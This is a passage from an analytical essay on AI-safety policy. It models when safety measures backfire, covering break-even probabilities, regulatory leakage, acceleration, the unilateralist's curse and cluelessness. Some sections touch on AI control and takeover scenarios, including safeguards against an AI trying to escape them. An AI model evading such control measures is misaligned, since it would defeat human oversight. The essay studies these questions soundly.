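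A joint rule also makes the other developers' existing work safer, which can matter more than preventing leakage. In the earlier example, suppose the developers beyond the rule's reach were already doing 40 units of work at a risk of 3 each. The world's total risk is 220 before the rule and 207 after it. If a joint rule reduces leakage from 50% to 10% and makes all of the other developers' work 20% safer, the total is:

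90 × 0.8 + 41 × 2.4 = 170

Only about 12 of the additional 37 points come from the lower leakage. The rest comes from making the 40 existing units safer.

Countries would have to agree on such a rule and verify compliance. Rendall and colleagues note that verification might require more monitoring than governments will accept, and that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A rule that one country obeys and another secretly breaks could cause more harmful leakage than a rule that one country openly adopts alone, because the country obeying the shared rule would not know it was falling behind.

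They suggest that cooperation on safety research might succeed even if stricter agreements fail. No government wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the formula, sharing safety methods lowers r2, which makes any remaining leakage less harmful. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, and sharing those could speed up the other country's progress.

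The United States and China moved slightly closer to joint rules in 2026. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

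An incident channel could help each country learn from the other's accidents and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But it does not limit what developers in either country may build or authorize anyone to inspect their work, so the talks do not reduce a company's incentive to escape strict rules in one country by moving work to the other.

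## How does a chance of backfire change the break-even probability?

The simple break-even formula, p* = C / (e × L), requires a known, positive efficacy (e), which decision-makers rarely have. A legislator might think that a proposed rule will probably make AI safer but has a one in five chance of mostly helping careless developers. The formula can handle this uncertainty if e is instead the average efficacy over the possible outcomes.

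### Expected efficacy

Let q be the backfire probability. If the measure works, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by a fraction g, and if it backfires, it raises that probability by a fraction b. Then:

expected efficacy = (1 − q) × g − q × b

p* = C / (L × expected efficacy)

The table applies this to a measure that costs $10 billion, guards against a loss of $100 trillion and has an efficacy of 1% if it works.

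| Backfire probability | p* if a backfire raises risk by 1% | p* if a backfire raises risk by 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.25% | 1.67% |
| 20% | 1.67% | 5% |
| 25% | 2% | none |
| 40% | 5% | none |
| 50% | none | none |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured g, b or q for any real measure against an AI catastrophe.

A small chance of backfire makes little difference. If the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit, a 20% chance of backfire raises the break-even probability from 1% to only 1.67%. The break-even probability then rises quickly, to 5% at a 40% chance of backfire, 10% at 45% and 50% at 49%. At a 50% chance, there is no break-even probability.

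In general, it vanishes when expected efficacy reaches zero, which happens at:

q = g / (g + b)

When harm and benefit are the same size, the break-even chance of backfire is 50%. It falls to 25% if the harm would be three times the benefit, and rises to 75% if the harm would be a third of the benefit. The odds that the measure works have to be better than the ratio of harm to benefit, so a measure that could do three times as much harm as good has to have odds better than three to one.

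This threshold doesn't depend on the cost or the loss, so making a measure cheaper cannot justify it once q reaches the threshold. The size of the loss does affect how abruptly the break-even probability rises near the threshold. If the catastrophe would cost $50 quadrillion, as in the earlier valuation of 5 billion deaths, the break-even probability is 0.01% at a backfire probability of 40% and 0.1% at 49%, but at 50% there is no break-even probability.

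A chance that a measure does nothing makes it less cost-effective, but only a chance of backfire can make it a bad idea even if it were free. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the measure is useless, and the remaining 10% is split between success and backfire in the same proportions as before. Expected efficacy is then a tenth of what it was and the break-even probability is ten times as high, but the threshold does not change.

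It is hard to say what values of q are realistic. One grantmaker who helps fund AI safety work doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of doing more good than harm. If so, q is at least 30% to 40%, and the break-even probability in the example is at least 2.5% to 5% when harm and benefit are equal. If backfires are typically three times as large as successes, there is no break-even probability. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, opens with its compiler's doubt that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to say which is larger without an arbitrary judgement. The table gives this some support, since moving q from 40% to 50% turns a reasonable purchase into one that achieves nothing on average, and few people could defend an estimate to within ten points.

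### Why alarm is not enough

People who want action on AI often argue from the size of the danger. Jones, for example, says that even a 1% probability of catastrophe would justify "economically large and meaningful" actions (Stanford GSB, 2026). This is a good argument for measures that are expected to reduce the risk on balance, because their benefit grows in proportion to the danger, but the harm from measures that are expected to raise the risk grows in the same way.

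If the backfire probability is 60% and g and b are both 1%, expected efficacy is −0.2%. The measure then adds $2 billion of expected loss if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, and $100 billion if it is 50%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely should therefore oppose this measure more strongly than someone who thinks it is unlikely.

People who agree that q is 60% should reject the measure whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. But two people who both put that probability at 10% will disagree about the measure if one puts q at 20% and the other at 60%. Evidence that AI is dangerous will not settle their disagreement unless it also bears on whether the measure works. Sometimes it does. For example, evidence that the regulated developers are already very careless makes leakage less worrying, because the developers who take over their work can hardly be much worse.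 A supporter of the rule still has to make that argument about q and b separately.

The exception is when catastrophe is almost certain. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so if someone puts the danger at 99.5%, a backfire can add at most half a point, while a measure that works with an efficacy of 1% would remove about a full point. An even chance of success is then enough, however badly the measure might backfire. A patient with a fatal illness who tries an untested drug reasons the same way. The exception applies to very few people, though. If a backfire raises risk by 3%, the ceiling makes no difference until the danger is above 97%. At the 5% or 10% typical of surveys, a backfire has plenty of room to raise the risk.

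### Harm that adds a fixed amount

So far we have assumed that a backfire multiplies the existing danger, but some backfires add about the same amount of danger however dangerous AI already is. Suppose researchers publish a detailed test of whether AI models can help people make a virus, and the test helps a terrorist. The added danger has little to do with how likely an AI takeover was.

Let d be the number of percentage points that such a backfire adds to the probability of catastrophe. The expected reduction in risk is now (1 − q) × g × p − q × d. Multiplying this by L, setting it equal to C and solving for p gives:

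p* = (C/L + q × d) / ((1 − q) × g)

In the example, C/L is 0.01 percentage points. If q is 20%, g is 1% and d is 0.1 percentage points, then q × d is 0.02 points, twice C/L. The break-even probability is 0.03 points divided by 0.8%, or 3.75%. Without the possible harm from backfire, it would be 1.25%, so that harm accounts for two-thirds of the break-even probability.

If the harm from a backfire is fixed, greater danger always makes the measure look better, because the benefit grows with the danger and the harm does not. The break-even probability is 12% when the chance of backfire, q, is 50%, 45% when q is 80%, and 100% when q is 90%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely enough can therefore justify a measure that will probably backfire.

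When the danger is 10%, a fixed harm that adds 0.1 percentage points equals a proportional harm that raises the risk by 1% of its current level. The fixed harm is worse at lower levels of danger and milder at higher ones. A defender may say that a side effect is trivial beside the danger of AI, and a critic may say that more danger makes the side effect worse. Both may be reasoning correctly, the defender about a fixed harm and the critic about a proportional one.

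### Converting acceleration into risk

Estimates of acceleration are usually in days or weeks, so comparing them with a measure's efficacy requires an assumption about how much risk a week adds. Suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. A week's acceleration then raises the probability by 1/52 of a point, or about 0.02 points. An efficacy of 1% lowers a 10% risk by 0.1 points, so a week's acceleration cancels about a fifth of the gain, and just over five weeks would cancel all of it.

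At this rate, the three days by which Christiano thought he had sped up AI would add about 0.008 percentage points of risk. Work with an efficacy of 0.08% on a 10% risk would offset that. The four to eight weeks that Habryka attributed to RLHF would add 0.08 to 0.15 points, and offsetting them would require an efficacy of about 0.8% to 1.5%.

An efficacy of 1% is a lot to expect of one project, however. Christiano equated a month of acceleration with ten months of the whole field's safety research. If a year of acceleration adds 1 percentage point of risk, a year of the field's research must then remove 0.1 points, which is an efficacy of 1% on a 10% risk. A project that does a thousandth of the field's work in a year would remove 0.0001 points, and bringing dangerous AI forward by 53 minutes would cancel that. A project that small is also unlikely to speed up a worldwide industry by much,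 so the limit is less strict than it sounds. Researchers could use the same calculation to check whether an acceleration of one day is negligible for their own project.

The value of a year of preparation is the least well-supported number in these calculations. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that researchers have put a lot of effort into predicting when very advanced AI will arrive, and apparently much less into how its arrival date affects the risk. If a year of preparation were worth 5 percentage points instead of 1, a week's acceleration would cancel nearly all the benefit of a 1% efficacy. If it were worth a tenth of a point, that would take a year's acceleration.

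The same work defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, from any source. On that definition, the earlier arrival of advanced AI could also reduce risk by protecting people from other dangers, such as pandemics. If those dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year and safe AI would end them, each year of acceleration raises total risk by 0.9 points instead of 1. The correction is small with these numbers, but acceleration would lower total risk if a year of preparation reduced risk by less than 0.1 points.

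One way to include acceleration in the break-even formula is as a fixed harm that is certain to occur. For the $10 billion measure with an efficacy of 1%, bringing dangerous AI forward by a week raises the break-even probability from 1% to about 2.9%. But treating this harm as fixed is odd, because if AI were not dangerous at all, a year of preparing for it would be worthless and losing a week of it would do no harm.

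It may be better to assume that a year of preparation removes a tenth of whatever danger there is, which is also 1 percentage point when the danger is 10%. A week's acceleration then raises the risk by about 0.19% of its existing level. The measure's efficacy falls from 1% to 0.81%, and its break-even probability rises to only about 1.2%. The two assumptions give the same result for someone who thinks the danger is 10%, but for someone who thinks it is 2%, the measure is worth buying only under the second assumption.

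### When efficacy depends on the danger

Averaging a measure's efficacy over good and bad outcomes works only if its efficacy is unrelated to how dangerous the world is. Otherwise, the average can have the wrong sign.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard to control. The probability of catastrophe is 2% if it is easy to control and 20% if it is hard. Suppose also that a measure has an efficacy of +1% in the first case and −0.5% in the second.

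| | Safer world | More dangerous world | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Efficacy | +1% | −0.5% | +0.25% |
| Change in risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.1 | +0.04 |

The measure raises expected risk from 11% to 11.04%, which adds $40 billion of expected loss if a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Multiplying the average danger by the average efficacy would wrongly give a reduction in risk of nearly 0.03 percentage points, worth $27.5 billion, or almost three times the measure's $10 billion cost.

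The simple average goes wrong because it counts both worlds equally, although there is ten times as much risk to raise or lower in the dangerous one. The correct figure weights each efficacy by the probability of catastrophe that goes with it:

(2 × 1% + 20 × −0.5%) / (2 + 20) = −0.36%

The break-even probability also becomes a maximum here instead of a minimum. As someone becomes more convinced that AI is hard to control, their overall probability of catastrophe rises and the measure looks worse. With these numbers, the measure is worth adopting only if the chance of being in the dangerous world is below about 8%, which puts the overall probability of catastrophe below 3.5%.

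Ordinary safety work could backfire in a similar way. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post, describes a feedback loop in which visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more worried, and their worry leads to more safety work, which then reduces both accidents and worry. Work that prevents small accidents may therefore replace safety work that those accidents would have prompted. If AI systems are likely to take over by default once they are able to, the best hope may be a frightening but containable incident beforehand that leads to a treaty, and preventing that incident could do slight harm. It would do no such harm if ordinary safety methods will be good enough.

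The post argues that companies should use good control measures once AI systems could take over without them, but preferably not much earlier. According to the post, waiting would do little harm, because early accidents might prompt safety work that prevents larger ones. The argument also depends on governments responding well to a serious incident and on the incident staying small enough to contain. Both are uncertain, and someone who doubts either has much less reason to expect negative efficacy in the dangerous world.

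A measure can also be more effective in the more dangerous world. An emergency halt to AI development might do a lot of good if AI is hard to control, but mostly harm if it is easy to control, perhaps by discrediting later warnings. Suppose the halt's efficacy is −1% in the safer world and +0.5% in the more dangerous one. The simple average is −0.25%, yet the halt lowers expected risk by 0.04 percentage points. A critic who rejected it for its negative average would make the same mistake as the defender of the first measure.

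### Economic models of spending on AI safety

Jones does not allow for spending that raises the risk. The model gives the probability of extinction after spending x as:

δ0 × [1 − φ × (1 − e^(−αx))]

Here δ0 is the probability without any spending, φ is the largest share of it that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly the share removed approaches that limit as spending rises. In the terms used so far, efficacy is φ × (1 − e^(−αx)), which starts at zero and rises towards φ.

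Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade, up to half of which spending can remove, and finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. This lowers the risk by 33%, to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen settings. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Suppose that with probability q the spending raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected reduction is then multiplied by 1 − 2q, which has the same effect as reducing the removable share. A backfire probability of 30%, for example, reduces a removable share of 50% to an effective 20%. Jones calculated that the best level of spending in that case was 5.9% of GDP. Solving the equation for higher values of q shows that spending should stop altogether when q passes about 38%.

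Jones's main conclusion therefore still holds if the chance of backfire is moderate, at least at the central settings. As that chance grows large, the conclusion fails some way before spending would raise risk on average, because a programme costing several per cent of GDP has to achieve a lot to be worthwhile. These results assume that all the spending succeeds or fails together, whereas a real programme would include some measures much more likely to backfire than others.

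*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, makes a stronger assumption. They ask how much of its consumption society would give up every year to replace a risky transition to advanced AI with one that is certain to go well. Even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's low risk estimates, they find that it would give up at least 10%. Since spending on AI safety is close to zero, they conclude that society is investing far too little in it.

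That calculation assumes 100% efficacy, so it measures what safety would be worth if spending were guaranteed to produce it. An efficacy of 1% would justify giving up very roughly 0.1% of consumption, which is still more than the world spends. If efficacy were negative, meaning the measures raised the risk, no spending on them would be justified. People would pay more for safety than they now spend on it, which is a strong reason to look for measures that work but a much weaker reason to fund existing ones.

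Harm appears more readily in models of how developers behave, including the race models in which a modest safety advance leads companies to cut more corners. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* gives another example, in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use and shares the revenue. Weak rules that fall mainly on the specialist can backfire, presumably because the general-purpose developer can then leave more of the safety work to the specialist. A model like this doesn't need an assumed value for q, because the companies' incentives determine whether the rules help or harm. But it shows only that a backfire is possible under certain conditions, and a legislator would still have to judge how likely those conditions are.

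### The Rethink Priorities models

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares charitable projects, explicitly included the possibility of harm in the cost-effectiveness model it released in 2023. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and the model runs 150,000 simulations with values drawn from those ranges. In most simulations the project makes no difference, in some it prevents extinction, and in a few it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings for AI projects included what the think tank called a nontrivial chance of backfire.

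The defaults for a very large project on AI misalignment, costing at least $8 billion, gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it would lower the risk and a 30% chance that it would raise it, and the harm was 30% as large as the benefit. For each unit of possible benefit, the expected efficacy is:

0.027 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.016

Nearly all of the increase in the break-even probability comes from the chance of having no effect, which multiplies it by 37. The chance of backfire raises it by only about 15% compared with treating every backfire as a harmless failure, because backfires are assumed to be small. If the harm were more than 2.3 times the benefit, the same 30% chance of backfire would make expected efficacy negative.

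No evidence supports these particular numbers. In the discussion of *Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, one of the developers told users to put "very little trust" in the default settings for projects, because the team had struggled to agree on them. A commenter was surprised that the large AI project had a higher chance of doing nothing than a small one, and would have expected it to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. A team member agreed. Another team member thought a few billion dollars would probably change things, even if not in the way anyone had hoped, so the large project would have a higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance of having a good one.

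One user who ran the large AI project with the default settings got an expected benefit equivalent to 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. More than 99.6% of the simulations showed no effect. With extra weight on bad outcomes, the value fell as low as −56. So the same project, with the same chance of backfire, can look excellent or harmful depending on how much the donor minds causing damage.

Rethink Priorities also found that when it allowed for a long future, the expected value of reducing extinction risk switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. This happened because very rare simulations with enormous consequences dominated the average, and 150,000 draws were too few to capture them reliably. The result stabilized after billions of draws, so the switches provide little evidence about whether AI safety work does harm.

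A more serious limitation is that the model draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative. This is the two-worlds problem again, except that the size of the loss varies instead of its probability. The team said that this relationship had received little study, and did not claim that it exists.

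In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a successor to this model to divide donations among several causes, including AI safety. The successor also allows for projects that backfire. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the model scores each charitable fund that might receive money under one or more worldviews, each of which includes an attitude to risk. Risk-averse worldviews penalise a chance of negative effects. *Methodology* also acknowledges that the model does not capture how one bad project could damage the prospects of others in areas such as AI policy.

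Other funders handle harm more simply. The ARM Fund makes grants to reduce AI risk. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, reviewers score each application from −5 to +5 and try to screen out projects with a high enough chance of doing serious damage, particularly by speeding up AI progress or making dangerous systems look safe.

The 2026 model also omits a distinction that matters for large budgets. Rethink Priorities assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, but does not distinguish between a project that becomes less likely to succeed as it grows and one that becomes more likely to backfire. Suppose the first $10 billion spent on a policy has an expected efficacy of 0.6% and the second has 0.3%. The second may simply do half as much good or harm, in which case a third might achieve 0.15%, and further spending will never do harm on average. Alternatively, the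 backfire probability may have risen from 20% to 35%, with g and b still at 1%. If it keeps rising at that rate, the third $10 billion will achieve nothing on average and the fourth will raise the risk by 0.3%. The first two results are the same in both cases, so a donor who looks only at expected efficacy could not tell whether further spending would eventually do harm.

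## How should one choose when the direction of the effect is uncertain?

Someone who cannot tell whether a measure would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe should first ask whether it is practical to find out. If it isn't, the choice depends on who else could take the measure, how much to trust weak evidence, and whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Designing the measure better can sometimes make the choice easier.

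### Learning before scaling

Take again the $10 billion measure that guards against a $100 trillion loss, and suppose it lowers a 10% risk by 1% of its level if it works and raises it by as much if it backfires. Either result changes the expected loss by $100 billion. If the chance of backfire is 40%, buying the measure immediately is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 10 = $10 billion

Someone who learned the direction of the effect first would buy the measure only if it worked:

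0.6 × (100 − 10) = $54 billion

Economists call the difference, $44 billion, the value of information. A perfect test would be worth at most this much, which here is more than four times the cost of the measure. The table shows how the value changes with the chance of backfire.

| Chance of backfire | Best choice without a test | Its value | Value of learning first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
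| 10% | buy | $70 billion | $81 billion | $11 billion |
| 40% | buy | $10 billion | $54 billion | $44 billion |
| 45% | either | 0 | $49.5 billion | $49.5 billion |
| 60% | do not buy | 0 | $36 billion | $36 billion |

Information is most valuable when the options look about equally good. It can also be very valuable when a measure will probably backfire, because a 40% chance of finding something useful justifies a good deal of research.

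Real tests are imperfect. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, its value falls from $44 billion to about $24 billion. If it is right only 55% of the time, it is worth almost nothing, because even a bad result would barely change the decision.

Reaching even 80% would be difficult, because a catastrophe may be decades away and there is only one history to observe. Telling a 9.9% risk from a 10% risk with ordinary statistical confidence would require about 1.4 million histories with the measure and as many without it. Researchers can test only individual steps, such as whether a technique improves capabilities or whether a law leads developers to relocate. A small trial may also miss the effects that matter most. A laboratory that tries a new safety method can see how the method affects its own model, but not whether the industry would take more risks if every developer had it.

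Waiting for the results also means going without any benefit from the measure in the meantime. At a 40% chance of backfire, learning first is better unless the delay would destroy more than 73% of the measure's benefit. At a 10% chance, the limit is only 12%. Delay is therefore reasonable when the direction of the effect is seriously in doubt, but "more research is needed" is a poor argument against a measure that will very probably help.

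### When many people can act alone

Sometimes several people or organisations could each take the same measure without anyone else's permission. For example, ten research groups might discover a safety technique that also makes AI much more capable, and any of them could publish it. Suppose publication would do harm, and each group independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it would do good. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

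1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in their model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic actor decides for everybody, and the more actors there are, the further from the truth the most optimistic one is likely to be. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one to start a plague of rabbits that destroyed large areas of farmland.

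The 65% figure assumes the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same misleading paper, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that somebody publishes could be as low as 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, but they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all.

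An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking how good the measure would probably be if everyone else had judged it harmful. Bidders in an auction do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value. In one version of the model, actors' errors are typically as large as the true differences between projects. A single actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. The threshold for each actor rises to 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two actors, and to one standard deviation when there are four.

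The third remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members still disagree. If the ten research groups voted, the chance that a majority would wrongly favour publication would be about 1 in 7,000. Groups that cannot communicate could each try to predict the result of such a vote. For example, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

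One objection to deference is that it can block good measures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent thinkers that the curse was a useful corrective. Past mavericks also rarely had the power to cause a global catastrophe, so their successes are a weak guide to what AI developers should do.

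Deference also requires deciding whom to consult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means would favour going ahead. For example, a vote among frontier AI laboratories would exclude everyone who thought it wrong to start such a laboratory.

Requiring unanimous agreement creates the opposite problem. If a rule would do good, but each of ten governments has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. A majority vote guards against both errors, but only if the losing side accepts the result.

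### How far to trust a weak estimate

Many unforeseeable consequences make no difference to a decision. Helping an old woman across the road slightly changes who meets whom that day, and therefore which children are born. One of those children might have a dictator among their descendants. But walking past could just as easily lead to a dictator, so the possibilities cancel out in expectation.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that some decisions are much harder than others because there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad. The dispute over AI safety research has the same structure. The arguments that safety research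 makes AI safer and that it brings dangerous AI sooner concern different things, so there is no reason to assume they balance exactly.

The orthodox response is to act on one's best estimate, however uncertain. Greaves accepts that this may be correct. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) defends it and describes the estimates in these cases as fragile, meaning that further evidence could easily change them. On this view, a fragile estimate is a reason to look for more evidence, but it is still the best available guide if one has to decide now.

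Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls this response naive, arguing that a precise probability greatly understates our ignorance. The alternative is to represent a person's beliefs by a set containing every probability that the evidence does not rule out. Mogensen considers a decision rule for such beliefs called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every probability in the set.

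Suppose the evidence allows any chance of backfire between 30% and 55% for the $10 billion measure. Its expected value then ranges from a gain of $30 billion to a loss of $20 billion. Someone following the orthodox view has to choose a single probability. At 44% they would buy the measure and at 46% they would not, though hardly anyone could defend one figure over the other. Under maximality, neither buying nor refusing is better, so both are permissible. Greaves also discusses a stricter rule that permits an option only if no alternative is better on any of the probabilities. That rule would forbid both buying and refusing, so it offers little guidance here.

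Having no preference between two options is different from thinking them equally good. If the price of the measure fell to $5 billion, someone who had thought the options equally good would buy it. Under maximality, the range would still run from a $15 billion loss to a $35 billion gain, so either choice would still be allowed. The two approaches agree once the evidence is good enough. For example, if research narrowed the chance of backfire to between 30% and 40%, the measure would be worth buying under both.

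Critics of maximality object that a single pessimistic probability can override all the others. Magnus Vinding's 2026 essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* proposes treating support for an option as a matter of degree. One possible score from the essay, reported by Aldred and Tremlett (2026, *Results*), divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If doing nothing counts as zero, the $10 billion measure scores 5/25, or 0.2, which is weak support. A measure whose value lay between a $1 billion loss and a $59 billion gain would score 0.97. Maximality treats both measures alike, which seems wrong. But the score needs definite ends to the range, and people who cannot agree on a best estimate may not agree on those either.

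### DiGiovanni's case against a verdict

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has applied this reasoning to AI safety. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people are unaware of many of the most important consequences of their actions, and that the consequences they do think of may be a biased sample. For instance, people who like taking action may find it easier to think of ways a project would help.

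DiGiovanni's example is AI control, the development of safeguards that would work even if an AI system were trying to escape them. The model multiplies the change in the probability of each long-term future by that future's value, then adds up the results. In one comparison, control work makes a future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and one run by benevolent people 1 point more likely. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7 units of value, the work does good overall when the human future is worth 2.0 units but harm when it is worth 0.2. In another comparison, the work makes a rogue AI future 0.2 percentage points less likely. It does good if that probability shifts to a future run by benevolent people, but harm if most of it shifts to other bad outcomes, such as a war that prevents anyone from settling space.

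DiGiovanni admits inventing these numbers and regards the lack of better ones as the point. The example shows how easily the sign can change, but it doesn't show that every value in the ranges is equally reasonable. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who doubt that a reasonable set of probabilities would include any that imply work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

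DiGiovanni also asks a much broader question than whether safety measures raise the risk of catastrophe, namely whether a measure improves the whole future of the universe for every being affected. A government that only wants to prevent a catastrophe in the coming decades does not need to compare human and AI civilisations in distant galaxies. It still has to worry about complacency, acceleration and a possible war, but it has some evidence about how companies and rival countries behave. A person could therefore accept DiGiovanni's argument and still think that a particular law would probably make people safer.

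Defenders of best estimates reply that a guess is worth following if it is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that nobody has direct evidence that guesses about such distant consequences are better than chance, and that people's biases may pull in either direction. Defenders also reply that one has to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that having to choose is not a reason to think one option has better consequences. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can guide the choice instead.

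In August 2026 a competition invited critics to refute the argument. Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition attracted 76 essays, but that the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 and said their views had not changed significantly. The outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose another approach, setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and acting on the rest. This approach might support a rule that protects today's chatbot users even if nobody knew how the rule would affect the race between laboratories. It might give no support to a measure whose only expected benefit was a lower risk of a distant catastrophe. It can also produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better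 than A. Its proponents argue that they can still apply it to a series of decisions without making choices that together leave them worse off.

### Why doing nothing is not a safe default

Being unsure whether a measure will help is not enough reason to refuse it. If it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk, refusing it has a 60% chance of leaving people in more danger than necessary. DiGiovanni does not treat inaction as special either, so evidence that gives no reason to take a measure also gives no reason to refuse it.

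What counts as doing nothing also depends on where one starts. For a legislature unsure about a proposed AI law, doing nothing means not passing it. If an earlier legislature had already passed the same law, doing nothing would mean keeping it. A rule of doing nothing when unsure would therefore lead to opposite choices about the same law. Campaigning against a measure is also an action, and a critic who stops a law that would have worked raises the risk, as does a supporter who helps pass one that backfires.

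The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize in the competition with an argument that can count against inaction even when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose there are two rival policies and two reasonable estimates of their effects. On one estimate, policy A gains $30 billion and policy B loses $20 billion, and on the other these values are reversed. Doing nothing is worth zero on both. Neither policy is clearly better than doing nothing, but tossing a coin to choose between them is, because it has an expected value of $5 billion on either estimate.

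Jesse Clifton, the third judge, was not sure that people with imprecise beliefs must prefer the coin toss. Clifton also thought an option gets very little support from being best on one estimate. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be best on one estimate but terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

### Aversion to causing harm and to risk

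Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, which gives them a strong reason to investigate before acting. In the $10 billion example, with a 40% chance of backfire, someone who counts harm they cause as 1.25 times as bad as harm they fail to prevent would value the measure at zero. Someone who counts it as twice as bad would value the measure at −$30 billion. Learning first with a perfect test would still be worth $54 billion to both of them, because they would never buy a harmful measure.

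How much extra weight to give harm caused by acting is a moral question, and the answer may depend on who is choosing. A private donor has no particular duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, but protecting people is a large part of a government's job, so a government has less excuse for treating a failure to act as the lesser wrong. How the harm comes about also matters. If a law shifts work to a reckless developer, that developer shares responsibility, although the danger to the public is the same.

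Aversion to risk and aversion to causing harm can lead to opposite choices, though the two are often confused. Buying the measure without a test gives a 60% chance of a 9.9% risk and a 40% chance of a 10.1% risk, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 9.98%, slightly lower than the 10% without it. Someone averse to the catastrophe itself should therefore favor the measure. If they gave the loss twice its usual weight, the measure would be worth $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Someone averse to having made things worse may refuse it, which protects their own record but leaves everyone at slightly higher risk.

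### Spreading effort over several measures

A funder who fears doing harm might divide the money among ten smaller measures, each with a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the possible effect. If each independently has a 40% chance of backfiring, the chance that together they raise the risk of catastrophe falls from 40% to about 17%. The expected benefit is the same, so this mainly helps funders who care about avoiding a bad result from their own spending. Dividing the money also makes it easier to compare measures and expand the ones that seem to work.

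The protection disappears if the measures backfire for the same reason. Work on robustness, honesty and preference training, for example, could all do harm by making AI more reliable, which attracts more investment. If that one factor determines whether all ten measures backfire, the chance of making things worse is still 40%. A funder would do better to combine measures that fail for different reasons. For instance, strict domestic rules do the most harm if foreign developers are careless, but in that case sharing safety methods with them may be especially useful.

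Spreading effort can even increase the danger if a single failure could be disastrous. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one backfires is over 99%. That hardly matters when small gains elsewhere can offset a small loss, but it is serious if any one project could release a dangerous discovery that nobody can take back.

### Redesigning the measure

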